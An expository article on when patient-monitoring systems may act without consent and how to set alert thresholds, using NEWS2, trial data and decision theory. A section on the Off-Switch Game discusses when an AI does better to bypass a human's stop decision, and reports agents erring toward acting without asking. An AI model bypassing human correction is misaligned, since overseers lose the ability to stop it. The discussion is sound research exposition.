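# When Monitoring AI Should Act Without Consent, and How to Set Its Escalation Thresholds

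## What a monitor can do, and what acting without consent means

A monitor is a system that tracks data about a person and can start a response. Hospital software that recalculates a risk score whenever a nurse enters a blood pressure is a monitor, and so is a watch that detects a fall and dials the emergency number. Many monitors only issue a warning and leave the next step to a person. Others page an emergency team, call an ambulance, alert a relative or adjust a treatment, sometimes before the patient or the responsible clinician has agreed to that particular step. A step taken without that agreement is a unilateral action. Anyone who builds or buys such a monitor has to decide when it may act unilaterally and set its escalation threshold, which is the level of estimated risk at which it moves to a stronger response.

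Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, which have worked on the problem longest. Rapid response teams are staff with critical-care skills who come to a ward patient before the heart stops. They spread through American hospitals after a safety campaign in 2005 and an accreditation goal in 2008, according to *Rapid Response Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In 2012 Britain's Royal College of Physicians launched a standard score for deciding whom to send to which patient, and revised it in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The rules are simple enough for a nurse to work out on paper. Agents built on language models came to this kind of work later. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of them from October 2023 to June 2025, and found that in about 92% of the studies an event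 in the data could not trigger the agent.

### One patient, six responses

Suppose a woman of 70 is on a general ward with pneumonia. A clip on her finger measures her oxygen saturation, the share of her haemoglobin carrying oxygen. It reads 96% in the morning, 94% after lunch and 92% by evening.

The least intrusive thing a monitor can do is record a patient's readings. This affects only her, mainly her privacy, and staff can correct a wrong entry without harm as long as nobody has acted on it. The next step up is to show advice to whoever opens her chart. The clinician is free to ignore it, so a bad recommendation is easy to undo, but an hour may pass before anyone opens the chart.

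An alert to the nurse's phone fixes that, but it burdens other people. The nurse leaves another patient to come and look. She can dismiss the alert in a second, but it has already interrupted her, and if she checks the patient at three in the morning, she wakes them. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026), written from a hospital in Wigan, lists broken sleep and anxiety among the harms of needless escalation.

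*Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes software at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul that computes a score similar to the British one each time a nurse records vital signs. At 7 or above, it texts the emergency team, which should reach the bedside within ten minutes. A wrong call puts patients on other wards at risk if they need the team at the same moment. The team can leave, but it can't recover the lost time. Among high-scoring patients, visits that ended in advice alone rose from 13.4% to 37.5% after the hospital switched the system on. Some of those visits were surely useful, but they also took up the team's time.

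If the woman were at home, the monitor might call an outside service. Ambulances are a shared resource too. When crews are short, Oslo's dispatch centre has less urgent patients wait to keep vehicles free for life-threatening calls, so moving one patient up the queue can move another down. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* (Græsli, Christensen and Toussaint, 2026) reports a median time from request to hospital of 43 minutes in the top priority and 85 minutes in the third. An outside call also discloses information. Even if a dispatcher recalls the ambulance, nobody can take back what a son, a landlord or a police officer has learned from the call.

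Finally, the monitor can turn up the oxygen itself. *Products, Performance, and Technological Development of Ambulatory Oxygen Therapy Devices*, a 2026 review, describes a portable device that adjusts the flow every second, between 0 and 8 litres a minute, based on the patient's average oxygen saturation over the previous 15 seconds. Mól, Vieira and colleagues found in *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (2024) that such devices kept intensive care patients within the prescribed range for about 25 percentage points more of the time than manual adjustment did. The change affects only the patient, and the device can reverse the setting a second later, but the effects on her body may take longer to reverse. Too much oxygen can damage organs, and in some people with chronic lung disease it causes a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide.

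So the number of people involved grows as the ladder goes from the chart to the ambulance, but the steps don't always become more severe. An extra half-litre of oxygen, for example, is usually easier to reverse than a phone call to a relative.

### Two permissions

A clinician and a patient may both have to agree before a monitor acts, but discussions of "autonomous" medical software often mention only one of them. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording the codes that American doctors use to report their services, sorts autonomous software into three levels. At the first, a clinician must accept or reject each recommendation. At the second, the software must leave a "reasonable opportunity to negate" the action before it happens. At the third, the action starts automatically and continues unless a clinician steps in. The association revised the guide in May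 2026, but the levels still cover only the clinician's approval, not the patient's consent.

A patient's consent and a clinician's approval can each exist without the other. A man who sets up a fall detector at home has agreed that it may call an ambulance, but no clinician has approved the call. When a doctor accepts a software recommendation and treats an unconscious patient, the doctor has approved the treatment without the patient's consent.

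The Seoul system sent its text straight to the emergency team. It did not alert the ward's own doctors and nurses, though they could see a colour-coded score in their patient list, and no step depended on asking the patient. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system at a hospital in Riyadh, where a wireless network relayed vital signs and scores to the team. Previously, a nurse had to work out the score and call.

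This is still ordinary care. Under the usual calling criteria in the AHRQ primer, any staff member may call the team because saturation has dropped below 90% despite extra oxygen, or because they are worried by how the patient looks. Some hospitals let relatives call as well. A junior nurse never needed the consultant's approval or the patient's signature to make that call, so automating it didn't change whose permission it needs. The team already works for the hospital treating the patient, and if she is awake she can refuse their help.

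If the same monitor called the police, the main objection would be its lack of permissions, which nobody would notice on the ward. The patient did not go to the police for care, and she cannot send officers away as she could a doctor. The officers may also act on what they find for reasons unrelated to her health.

Clinicians can also approve actions in advance by setting limits. A doctor who prescribes a saturation range for an automatic oxygen device has approved every adjustment within that range. The University of York's guidance on AI in health care, *2.6 Handling change during operation*, recommends setting both soft and hard limits. The system may cross a soft limit, but this signals that a clinician will soon have to take over. It must never exceed a hard limit.

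### The forms consent can take

When her oxygen saturation is 94%, the woman with pneumonia is awake, and a nurse can ask whether she wants oxygen. When a patient can consent on the spot, there is little excuse for relying on anything weaker. She could also have given advance consent by agreeing at admission that the team should come if her saturation fell below some level. That consent is weaker because she gave it before she knew what the night would be like, perhaps by ticking a box. Sometimes another person gives advance consent for the patient. In *Closed‐loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants*, a randomised trial at King's College Hospital in London, parents gave written consent before their babies joined the trial, in which half the ventilators adjusted the oxygen automatically.

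A check-in reverses the order: the device announces what it is about to do and gives her, say, thirty seconds to cancel. Pressing the button makes her wishes clear, but if she doesn't press it, she may have passed out or just left the device by the sink. A design that acts on her silence relies on presumed consent, the assumption that a person who cannot answer would say yes. That assumption is very safe for giving oxygen to an unconscious patient, but much less safe for calling an estranged brother.

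Consent can be presumed only when a person is unable to answer. If she could have answered and nobody asked, there is no consent, and calling it presumed hides the choice not to ask.

Whoever sets up a monitor also needs to check exactly what a person has refused. The Seoul hospital left patients with do-not-resuscitate orders out of its automatic screening, although staff could still call the team for them. Such an order covers only resuscitation after the heart stops, not antibiotics or a visit from the team, so the hospital withheld screening that the order did not rule out.

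A shortage of oxygen can cause confusion, and a confused patient may be unable to agree or refuse. New confusion also adds 3 points to her NEWS2 score, which makes the system more likely to act when she may be unable to consent.

Wearing the clip does not answer these questions. A patient who consents to being monitored agrees to the collection of readings and to who sees them, but not necessarily to what happens next. A man may want his cardiologist to see his heart trace without wanting an ambulance sent to his home because of it. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians separates decisions about monitoring from decisions about treatment. For patients near the end of life, staff should discuss stopping routine scoring with the patient or family and record the decision in the notes. They should separately consider how far treatment should go, the "ceiling of care", at every score.

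### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a response

NEWS2 scores each of six measurements from 0 to 3, with more points for readings further from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen. The total determines how often staff must repeat the measurements and who must come to see the patient. The woman's readings for the day are below, with points in brackets.

| | Morning | After lunch | Evening | Night |
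|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 21 (2) | 23 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% (0) | 94% (1) | 92% (2) | 92% (2) |
| Air or oxygen | air (0) | air (0) | air (0) | oxygen (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 (0) | 122 (0) | 116 (0) | 112 (0) |
| Pulse | 86 (0) | 94 (1) | 104 (1) | 112 (2) |
| Consciousness | alert (0) | alert (0) | alert (0) | newly confused (3) |
| Temperature, °C | 37.6 (0) | 37.9 (0) | 38.4 (1) | 38.4 (1) |
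| **Total** | **0** | **4** | **6** | **12** |
| Repeat measurements | every 12 hours | every 4–6 hours | every hour | continuously |
| Who must respond | nobody new | a registered nurse, who decides whether to escalate | a clinician skilled in acute illness, urgently | a team with critical-care skills, as an emergency |

The main thresholds are total scores of 5 and 7. A single measurement that scores 3 also triggers an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, even when the total is low.

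The score is less precise than the table suggests, because extra oxygen adds 2 points whether the patient needs a little or a lot. If a patient's oxygen needs are rising fast, her total score may not change. The Royal College of Physicians' current web page, *The National Early Warning Score*, warns about this problem in Covid-19 and tells staff to escalate after any increase in oxygen.

The same reading can also mean different things in different patients. Doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92% in people whose lungs retain carbon dioxide, and a clinician can switch the chart to a second oxygen scale for them. A saturation of 91% scores 3 on the ordinary scale and 0 on the second. The original version had no second scale, and the College's reviewers worried that staff were giving these patients too much oxygen to lower their scores.

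People make the final decision, but they have more freedom to escalate than to hold back. Any attending professional who is worried can escalate regardless of the score. One who thinks the score is too high should consult someone more senior, and staff should record their reasons for not acting in the notes. Hospitals may automate the calculation and the alerts, provided they don't change the thresholds.

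### How often an alert is right

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that a monitor catches. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that turn out to be real. The relationship between the two depends on the base rate, which is how common the emergency is among the people being monitored.

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues calculated several scores for 362,926 admissions to seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses. They counted patients as deteriorating if they died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care, which happened in 4.6% of admissions. The table scales their counts to 10,000 patients for the original NEWS, which performed almost identically to NEWS2.

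| Of 10,000 patients | Alert at 5 or more | Alert at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate, with an alert | 387 | 310 |
| Deteriorate, no alert | 73 | 150 |
| Do not deteriorate, but have an alert | 2,790 | 1,109 |
| Do not deteriorate, no alert | 6,750 | 8,431 |
| **Sensitivity** | **84%** | **67%** |
| **Positive predictive value** | **12%** | **22%** |

Even at the emergency threshold, almost four in five alerts concern patients who neither go to intensive care nor die on the ward. This count understates how useful the alerts are, because an alert is counted as false if it brings a doctor who gives antibiotics in time for the patient to stay on the ward.

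The figures above look better because they are counted per stay, and a patient has many chances to reach the threshold during a stay. When Edelson and colleagues took one observation at a time and looked 24 hours ahead, a score of 5 or more had a sensitivity of only 52% and a positive predictive value of 9.5%.

Alarms are often false in large part because the event they predict is rare. Suppose the threshold of 7 had the same sensitivity and specificity in a population in which 1% deteriorate. Of 10,000 people, 100 would deteriorate and the rule would catch 67 of them, but about 1,150 of the other 9,900 would also set it off. The positive predictive value would fall from 22% to between 5% and 6%. The Oslo figures show the same effect within one set of patients. Among people for whom health staff had requested an ambulance, 0.5% died within a day and 7.3% within 30 days. A NEWS2 of 5 or more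 had a positive predictive value of 1.4% for death within a day and 12.8% for death within 30 days.

A change of setting can also make the score itself less predictive. *Clinical acuity and National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) of remotely monitored patients* covers "virtual wards", where staff follow patients in their own homes. If we pair each patient who later went into hospital with each who did not, the one who went into hospital had the higher first score in only about 55% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

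Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 in the Yale data spares 1,681 patients a false alert but misses 77 more who deteriorate, or about 22 false alerts avoided for each extra miss. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the burden of a false alert, which is much smaller for a text to a nurse than for an ambulance. Judging the trade also requires knowing the risk each score represents, since a score of 7 is not a probability. The College settled on 5 and 7 after looking at how many alerts each score would generate and how well the scores predicted death in hospital. That method keeps the workload manageable but doesn't account for the harm of missing a patient relative to the burden of an unnecessary visit.

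## Theory: how to derive a threshold for acting, asking or waiting

Unlike the Royal College of Physicians, decision theory starts with the consequences of a monitor being right or wrong and works back to the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer derived the basic formula in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013) extends it to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is close to what a monitor does when it calls for help.

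### The treatment threshold

Suppose the woman with pneumonia has gone home, still wearing the clip, and the monitor can call an ambulance. She is either in danger or fine, and the monitor either calls or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, assign a cost to each and show that only two differences matter. If she is in danger, a call leaves her better off by some amount B. If she is fine, a call does some amount of harm C. When the probability of danger is p, calling is worthwhile if

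pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

In an invented example, a call in a real emergency does 50 times as much good as a needless call does harm (B = 50, C = 1), so the threshold is 1/51, or 2.0%. If a needless call does five times as much harm (C = 5) and B stays the same, the threshold rises to 5/55, or 9.1%. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life.

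The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of harms that a threshold implies, which may be more useful to a hospital that already has one. A 20% threshold for calling help implies that a missed emergency is only four times as bad as a wasted trip. If the staff who run the monitor think that ratio is absurd, the threshold is wrong. Nixon and colleagues apply the same check to a healthy woman of 40 who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judged that it wouldn't be, and recommended waiting.

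B is easy to overstate because it measures the good that the response does, which can be small even when the emergency is terrible. If the ambulance can help in only half of real emergencies, B falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold rises to 3.8%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a related mistake. The 1975 model uses the probability that a patient has a disease and, separately, the harm the disease would do. Deterioration scores predict the harm itself, such as death or a transfer to intensive care, so anyone who puts that prediction into the old formula and then discounts B for the chance of a bad outcome counts the same risk twice. For these scores, the paper sets the threshold at the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster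 and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold is 5%.

C includes the crew's time, the woman's broken night, whatever the neighbours learn, and staff's slower response to alarms after many false ones. Parts of C change from day to day. For example, C goes up when an intensive care unit is full. *Early Warning Index for Patient Deteriorations in Hospitals* (Bertsimas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system at a large American hospital where clinicians adjust the alert thresholds to allow for scarce intensive care beds and alert fatigue.

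Each option, from the chart to the ambulance, has its own B and C, and its threshold depends on what other options are available. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nurse could phone the woman first, at a tenth of the cost of a needless ambulance (C = 0.1) and with less than half the benefit (B = 20). The phone call becomes worthwhile at a risk of 0.5%. The ambulance now has to be better than the phone call, not just better than doing nothing, so its threshold rises from 2.0% to 2.9%. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that offer help unprompted, proves a general version of this result. It also shows that some options are never the best choice at any level of risk, so a designer can drop them.

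### When the risk estimate is wrong

All of this assumes that p is accurate. A monitor is well calibrated when its predicted risks match how often the event happens, so that about 10 in 100 of the patients it puts at 10% have the event. Researchers more often report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients from low risk to high. A model can rank patients perfectly and still give risks that are useless for comparing with a threshold. As Vickers and colleagues point out, dividing every prediction by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably turn down a biopsy.

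Calibration can matter more than ranking in practice. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, both validated in 2 million patients. One model overestimated risk, though it ranked patients very slightly better than the other. At the usual threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model selected 110.

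A monitor that is well calibrated in one setting can be miscalibrated in another. If engineers develop it in a university hospital, where emergencies are common, it will tend to overestimate risk in people's homes. Suppose the true risk at home is a fifth of the risk shown. When the monitor shows 2%, the true risk is 0.4%, so calls at that reading include 249 needless ones for every real emergency. With B = 50 and C = 1, each call does about 0.8 units of net harm on average. Underestimates do more harm per patient when B is large. If the monitor shows 1% for someone whose true risk is 10%, it doesn't call, and the patient misses an expected gain of 4.1 units.

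An overfitted model, which has learned the noise in its original data, makes both errors, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. These errors can cancel out in the average, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting predicted against observed risk across the whole range. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who didn't. If 2% of patients have the event, reaching that minimum means following 10,000 people, which may take a small hospital years.

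Refitting a model to local data can correct poor calibration. A model for blocked coronary arteries, developed at 18 European and American centres, gave risk estimates that were too high and too extreme in Innsbruck, and refitting improved them. But a buyer often can't tell whether a model needs refitting. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models in heart surgery, studies of machine-learning models still omit calibration more often than any other measure.

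### Comparing thresholds by net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to compare alert rules on real data in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They count each true alert as income and each false alert as spending, and use the threshold as the exchange rate between them:

net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients,

where t is the threshold probability. The fraction t / (1 − t) is just C/B from the first formula. At a threshold of 2.0%, a false alert cancels one-fiftieth of a true one. A decision curve plots the result over a range of thresholds, and compares each rule with alerting for everybody and for nobody.

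Edelson and colleagues published enough counts from Yale for a small version of this calculation. The table gives the net benefit of the original NEWS per 10,000 patients, in units of one true alert, for the two invented cost ratios.

| Rule | B/C = 50 (threshold 2.0%) | B/C = 10 (threshold 9.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for everybody | 269 | −494 |
| Alert at 5 or more | **331** | 108 |
| Alert at 7 or more | 288 | **199** |
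| Alert for nobody | 0 | 0 |

Which cut-off is better therefore depends on the ratio of B to C. Among these four rules, a cut-off of 7 is best when B is between about 3.6 and 22 times C, and a cut-off of 5 is best when B is between about 22 and 92 times C. Above about 92, the hospital would do better to send someone to every patient. Staff who cannot agree on an exact ratio may still agree on which of these ranges it falls in.

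The threshold applies to the patients a lower cut-off adds, so it's a mistake to compare it with the positive predictive value, which covers everyone at or above the cut-off. In the same data from Yale, 12% of the patients who reached a score of 5 deteriorated. That is above a threshold of 9.1%, but the group includes the sickest patients, who would have set off an alert at 7 anyway. Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 5 adds only the patients whose score peaked at 5 or 6, and about 4.4% of them deteriorated. If the threshold is 9.1%, those patients shouldn't trigger an alert.

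Net benefit can also include the burden of the monitor itself. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people you would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer for a finger clip worn every night were 200, the monitor would need a net benefit of more than 50 true alerts per 10,000 wearers to outweigh the burden of wearing it. This burden hardly matters on a ward, where nurses measure vital signs anyway.

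A decision curve assumes that every true alert brings the full benefit, even if the team arrives and can do nothing. It can therefore rule out a bad threshold, but it can't show that acting on a good one saves anyone.

### People who would refuse

The formula so far assumes that anyone in danger wants help. Some people don't. A man with advanced cancer may have decided to die at home, and a woman may fear the ambulance bill more than the fall. Say that a share r of the people in danger would refuse, and that helping them anyway does them harm D. The monitor should then act when

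p[(1 − r)B − rD] > (1 − p)C.

With invented values of r = 0.2, B = D = 50 and C = 1, the bracket is 40 − 10 = 30, and the threshold rises from 2.0% to 3.2%. The bracket falls to zero when r reaches B / (B + D), which is 0.5 here, and from that point the monitor should never act, even if it is certain of the emergency. This cutoff depends heavily on how bad it is to be rescued against one's will. If unwanted help is only a nuisance, with D = 10, refusals would have to reach 83% before the monitor should stop acting altogether.

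But "never act" is the right answer only for a monitor that can't tell who would refuse help. If the same population, half of whom would refuse, had said during setup whether they wanted help, the monitor could use a threshold of 2.0% for those who did and leave the others alone. Its average value per real emergency would then rise from 0 to 25 units. At r = 0.2, advance answers raise that value from 30 to 40. Djulbegovic and colleagues go further and set each patient's threshold in proportion to how much that person minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, so the threshold doubles for someone who minds them twice as much.

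Many people would object to the formula because it counts a refusal as a disadvantage that a large enough benefit can outweigh. At r = 0.2, the benefit to the four people who want help can justify an action that only harms the fifth. On the opposing view, a refusal limits what anyone may do, however large the benefit. Tang and colleagues take this view, writing that authorization "cannot be only a soft penalty that sufficiently large utility can offset". Their model first removes every action that lacks permission or carries too high a chance of severe harm, then picks the best of those left. The record of permissions changes only when someone verifiably gives or withdraws consent, so software can't infer permission from the user's behaviour.

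This view gives less clear guidance when nobody knows what the person wants. If authorization is unknown, Tang and colleagues let the system ask for it but not take outside action. Applied strictly, that rule would leave an unconscious woman on the floor without help because she hadn't given authorization in advance. They do exempt escalations that a protocol requires, which would allow the system to get her help, but whoever writes the protocol must then decide when acting without consent is justified.

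The two views can be combined by letting a known refusal rule out the action whatever the risk, and using the formula for people who have said nothing. For them, r should be the share who would refuse among people who had a fair chance to opt out and didn't. That share ought to be lower than the share in the whole population.

### Asking first

A monitor can often do something between acting and staying silent. Pauker and Kassirer added a middle option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, she treats at once. In between, she orders a test and lets the result decide. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same idea to software. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated how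 likely the user was to want a meeting added to the calendar. At low probabilities it did nothing, at high ones it drafted the appointment, and in between it asked the user. Users could set both thresholds themselves.

If the user ignored the question, LookOut dropped the matter. A fall detector with a check-in calls for help if the wearer doesn't answer, because it treats silence as evidence of an emergency. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 alarms (2%) are real and 9,800 are false. If wearers cancel 90% of the false alarms and nobody in a real emergency answers, 1,180 alarms remain, 200 of them real. The chance that an unanswered alarm is real is therefore about 17%, up from 2% before the check-in, and needless calls fall from 9,800 to 980.

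The result depends on people noticing the prompt. If they cancel only half of the false alarms, because the watch is often on the bedside table, a lack of response raises the estimated risk to just 3.9%.

Asking also delays help in a real emergency. Suppose B = 50 and C = 1 as before, the annoyance of each prompt to a healthy wearer counts as a harm of 0.05, and wearers cancel 90% of false alarms. The best policy then depends on how much of the benefit is lost because of the delay. All the values in this table are invented.

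| Benefit lost to the delay | Do nothing | Ask first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | below 0.3% | 0.3% to 30% | above 30% |
| 20 of 50 | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 4.1% | above 4.1% |
| 45 of 50 | below 2.0% | never | above 2.0% |

The rule behind the table is that asking is worth considering only if the share of the benefit that survives the delay is larger than the share of the false-alarm harm that remains after asking. Here 15% of that harm remains, because 10% of false alarms still lead to a call and the prompts themselves are annoying. A thirty-second delay matters little after a broken hip but more when a heart has stopped, so using one countdown for every kind of alarm is probably a mistake.

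Some people in real emergencies will also cancel the alarm. A confused woman may press "I'm fine", and so may a man who has mistaken a heart attack for indigestion. If this happens in one real emergency in ten, at a 2% risk the check-in loses 20 rescues across the 10,000 alarms, worth 1,000 units, but avoids 8,820 needless calls, worth 8,820 units. At a 20% risk, it loses rescues worth 10,000 units and avoids calls worth only 7,200. But some of the people who cancel will be refusing help they don't want, and those missed rescues don't count as losses.

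Another problem with the table is that it has the monitor start asking at a risk of 0.3%, because each prompt is such a small burden. That is far below the point where it would have called an ambulance, and people who get prompts all day stop reading them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem for AI agents that share one busy human. An agent can search for an answer itself before interrupting, and it should accept more failed searches when the penalty for asking is higher. In one example, it asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

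Waiting for another reading works much like asking. Tang and colleagues assign silence its own value because the system can look again and act later. If a second oxygen reading ten minutes later would clear 60% of the false alarms and miss no real ones, it is worth waiting for only if more than 40% of the benefit of acting would remain. Designers may undervalue this option if they treat a test result as simply yes or no. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan, 2026) shows that the 1980 model recommends too little testing when it treats a graded result as binary. The length of a silence can also vary, so a monitor could use a shorter countdown when the risk is higher.

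The monitor could also ask a clinician to decide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) supports handing over a decision only when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. If the doctor on call would be just as unsure, there is no point in waking her. Handing over is most useful just before an irreversible step, which favours asking before the call to the estranged brother but not before every half-litre of oxygen.

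However far silence raises the probability of danger, the share of silent people who would have refused may not have changed at all.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses how uncertainty about a person's wishes affects the case for asking. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. She knows this value but can't write it down for the robot in advance.

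If she judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +50 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −50. Acting immediately is worth 40 − 10 = 30 on average. Waiting is worth 40, since she blocks the bad cases. The same figures apply to a population in which a fifth would refuse, and the 10 extra units are the average value of finding out who would refuse.

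The gain disappears if the robot is certain about what she wants. It then learns nothing from her answer, and if it also thinks she might press the wrong button, it does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should leave machines uncertain about their objectives, but only as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Too little uncertainty makes a machine hard to correct, and too much makes it stop to ask so often that it gets little done. Its estimate of the person's wishes therefore needs to be calibrated, as its estimate of her risk does. Current AI agents seem to err towards acting. *DelegationBench* (2026), which has 156 scenarios about when to ask, found that every model tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action.

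The case for waiting also weakens when the person judges badly. If she presses the wrong button a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 40 − 50e, which beats acting only while e is below 20%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve, they derive

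gain from waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the value, and σ² is its uncertainty about that value. R measures how strongly the human's permission depends on whether the action is good for her, and Pr(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A person who answers at random has an R of zero, so her corrections only do harm.

Later work kept the main result and relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

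The original game leaves out delay and assumes the human can always answer. Suppose she can answer only 75% of the time and the robot treats silence as a no. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 40 = 30, the same as acting at once, and at any lower response rate it is worth less than acting. If the robot treats silence as a yes, waiting keeps its advantage, minus any harm from the delay, which is the reason to place a call when a check-in goes unanswered. That default doesn't help the woman with pneumonia once she is confused, because she may still answer the prompt, but unreliably.

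## Trials and roll-outs of alerts that call hospital staff

To measure B, the benefit of responding to a real emergency, hospitals have switched alerts on for some patients and not for others, and compared their outcomes. These comparisons are needed because B can't be worked out from a score's accuracy.

The programmes differ most in who receives the alert. It can go to the doctors and nurses already looking after the patient, to nurses elsewhere who check the patient's record before passing the alert on, or directly to the rapid response team. In each case the monitor sends the alert without first getting consent from the patient or her doctor, and staff handle the treatment.

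### Alerts to the ward team

The least intrusive of these alerts is a coloured icon that appears without a sound or pop-up. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested software that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours from the way nurses keep their records. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on her more often and write more than hospital policy requires, sometimes well before her vital signs change. The software shows the risk as a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, on the patient list that staff see when they log in. The hospitals kept their existing rules for escalating care, so a red icon did not require staff to act.

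The trial ran in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to go without it, and analysed 60,893 admissions. They counted 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without it. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying at any given moment was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and stays were about 15 hours shorter on average.

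That is a large effect for an icon, and the way the researchers counted deaths may exaggerate it. They followed each patient only to the first serious event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer, not a death. The risk of an unexpected transfer was 25% higher with the icon. The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than the same patients would have had without it. Nearly all the additional transferred patients would have to die to cancel the benefit, which is unlikely.

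But sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was the first event for another 3,039 patients. If 15% of them later died, the count left out as many deaths as it included. Sepsis was slightly rarer with the icon, so those deaths may well have been rarer too, but a count of every death in hospital would be more convincing.

The ethics boards at both hospital groups let the trial run without asking patients for consent. That seems reasonable for an icon that only staff could see. But the trial is little help in choosing a threshold, because staff decided for themselves how to respond to a yellow or red icon.

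Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested an alert that used a much cruder rule but required a response. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. The woman with pneumonia would have had one sign in the evening, when her breathing reached 23 a minute, and a second at night, once she was confused. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who had to acknowledge it and document what they did. The hospitals also trained ward staff in how to respond.

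The trial covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and about 60,000 adults. At first the software ran silently on every ward, recording alerts without showing them to staff. Every two months another five wards, in random order, switched to visible alerts, until all 45 had them. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare each ward with its own past and with wards that don't have visible alerts yet. The second comparison mattered a great deal because the trial began in October 2019 and Covid-19 arrived a few months later. A plain before-and-after study would have mixed up the effects of the alerts with those of the pandemic.

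According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024), patients on wards with visible alerts were significantly less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. One weakness of the design is that most wards had no alerts early in the trial and most had them late, so the result depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for changes over time. Training also makes the effect of the alerts harder to isolate, because a nurse who has just taken a course on sepsis may spot it without an alert.

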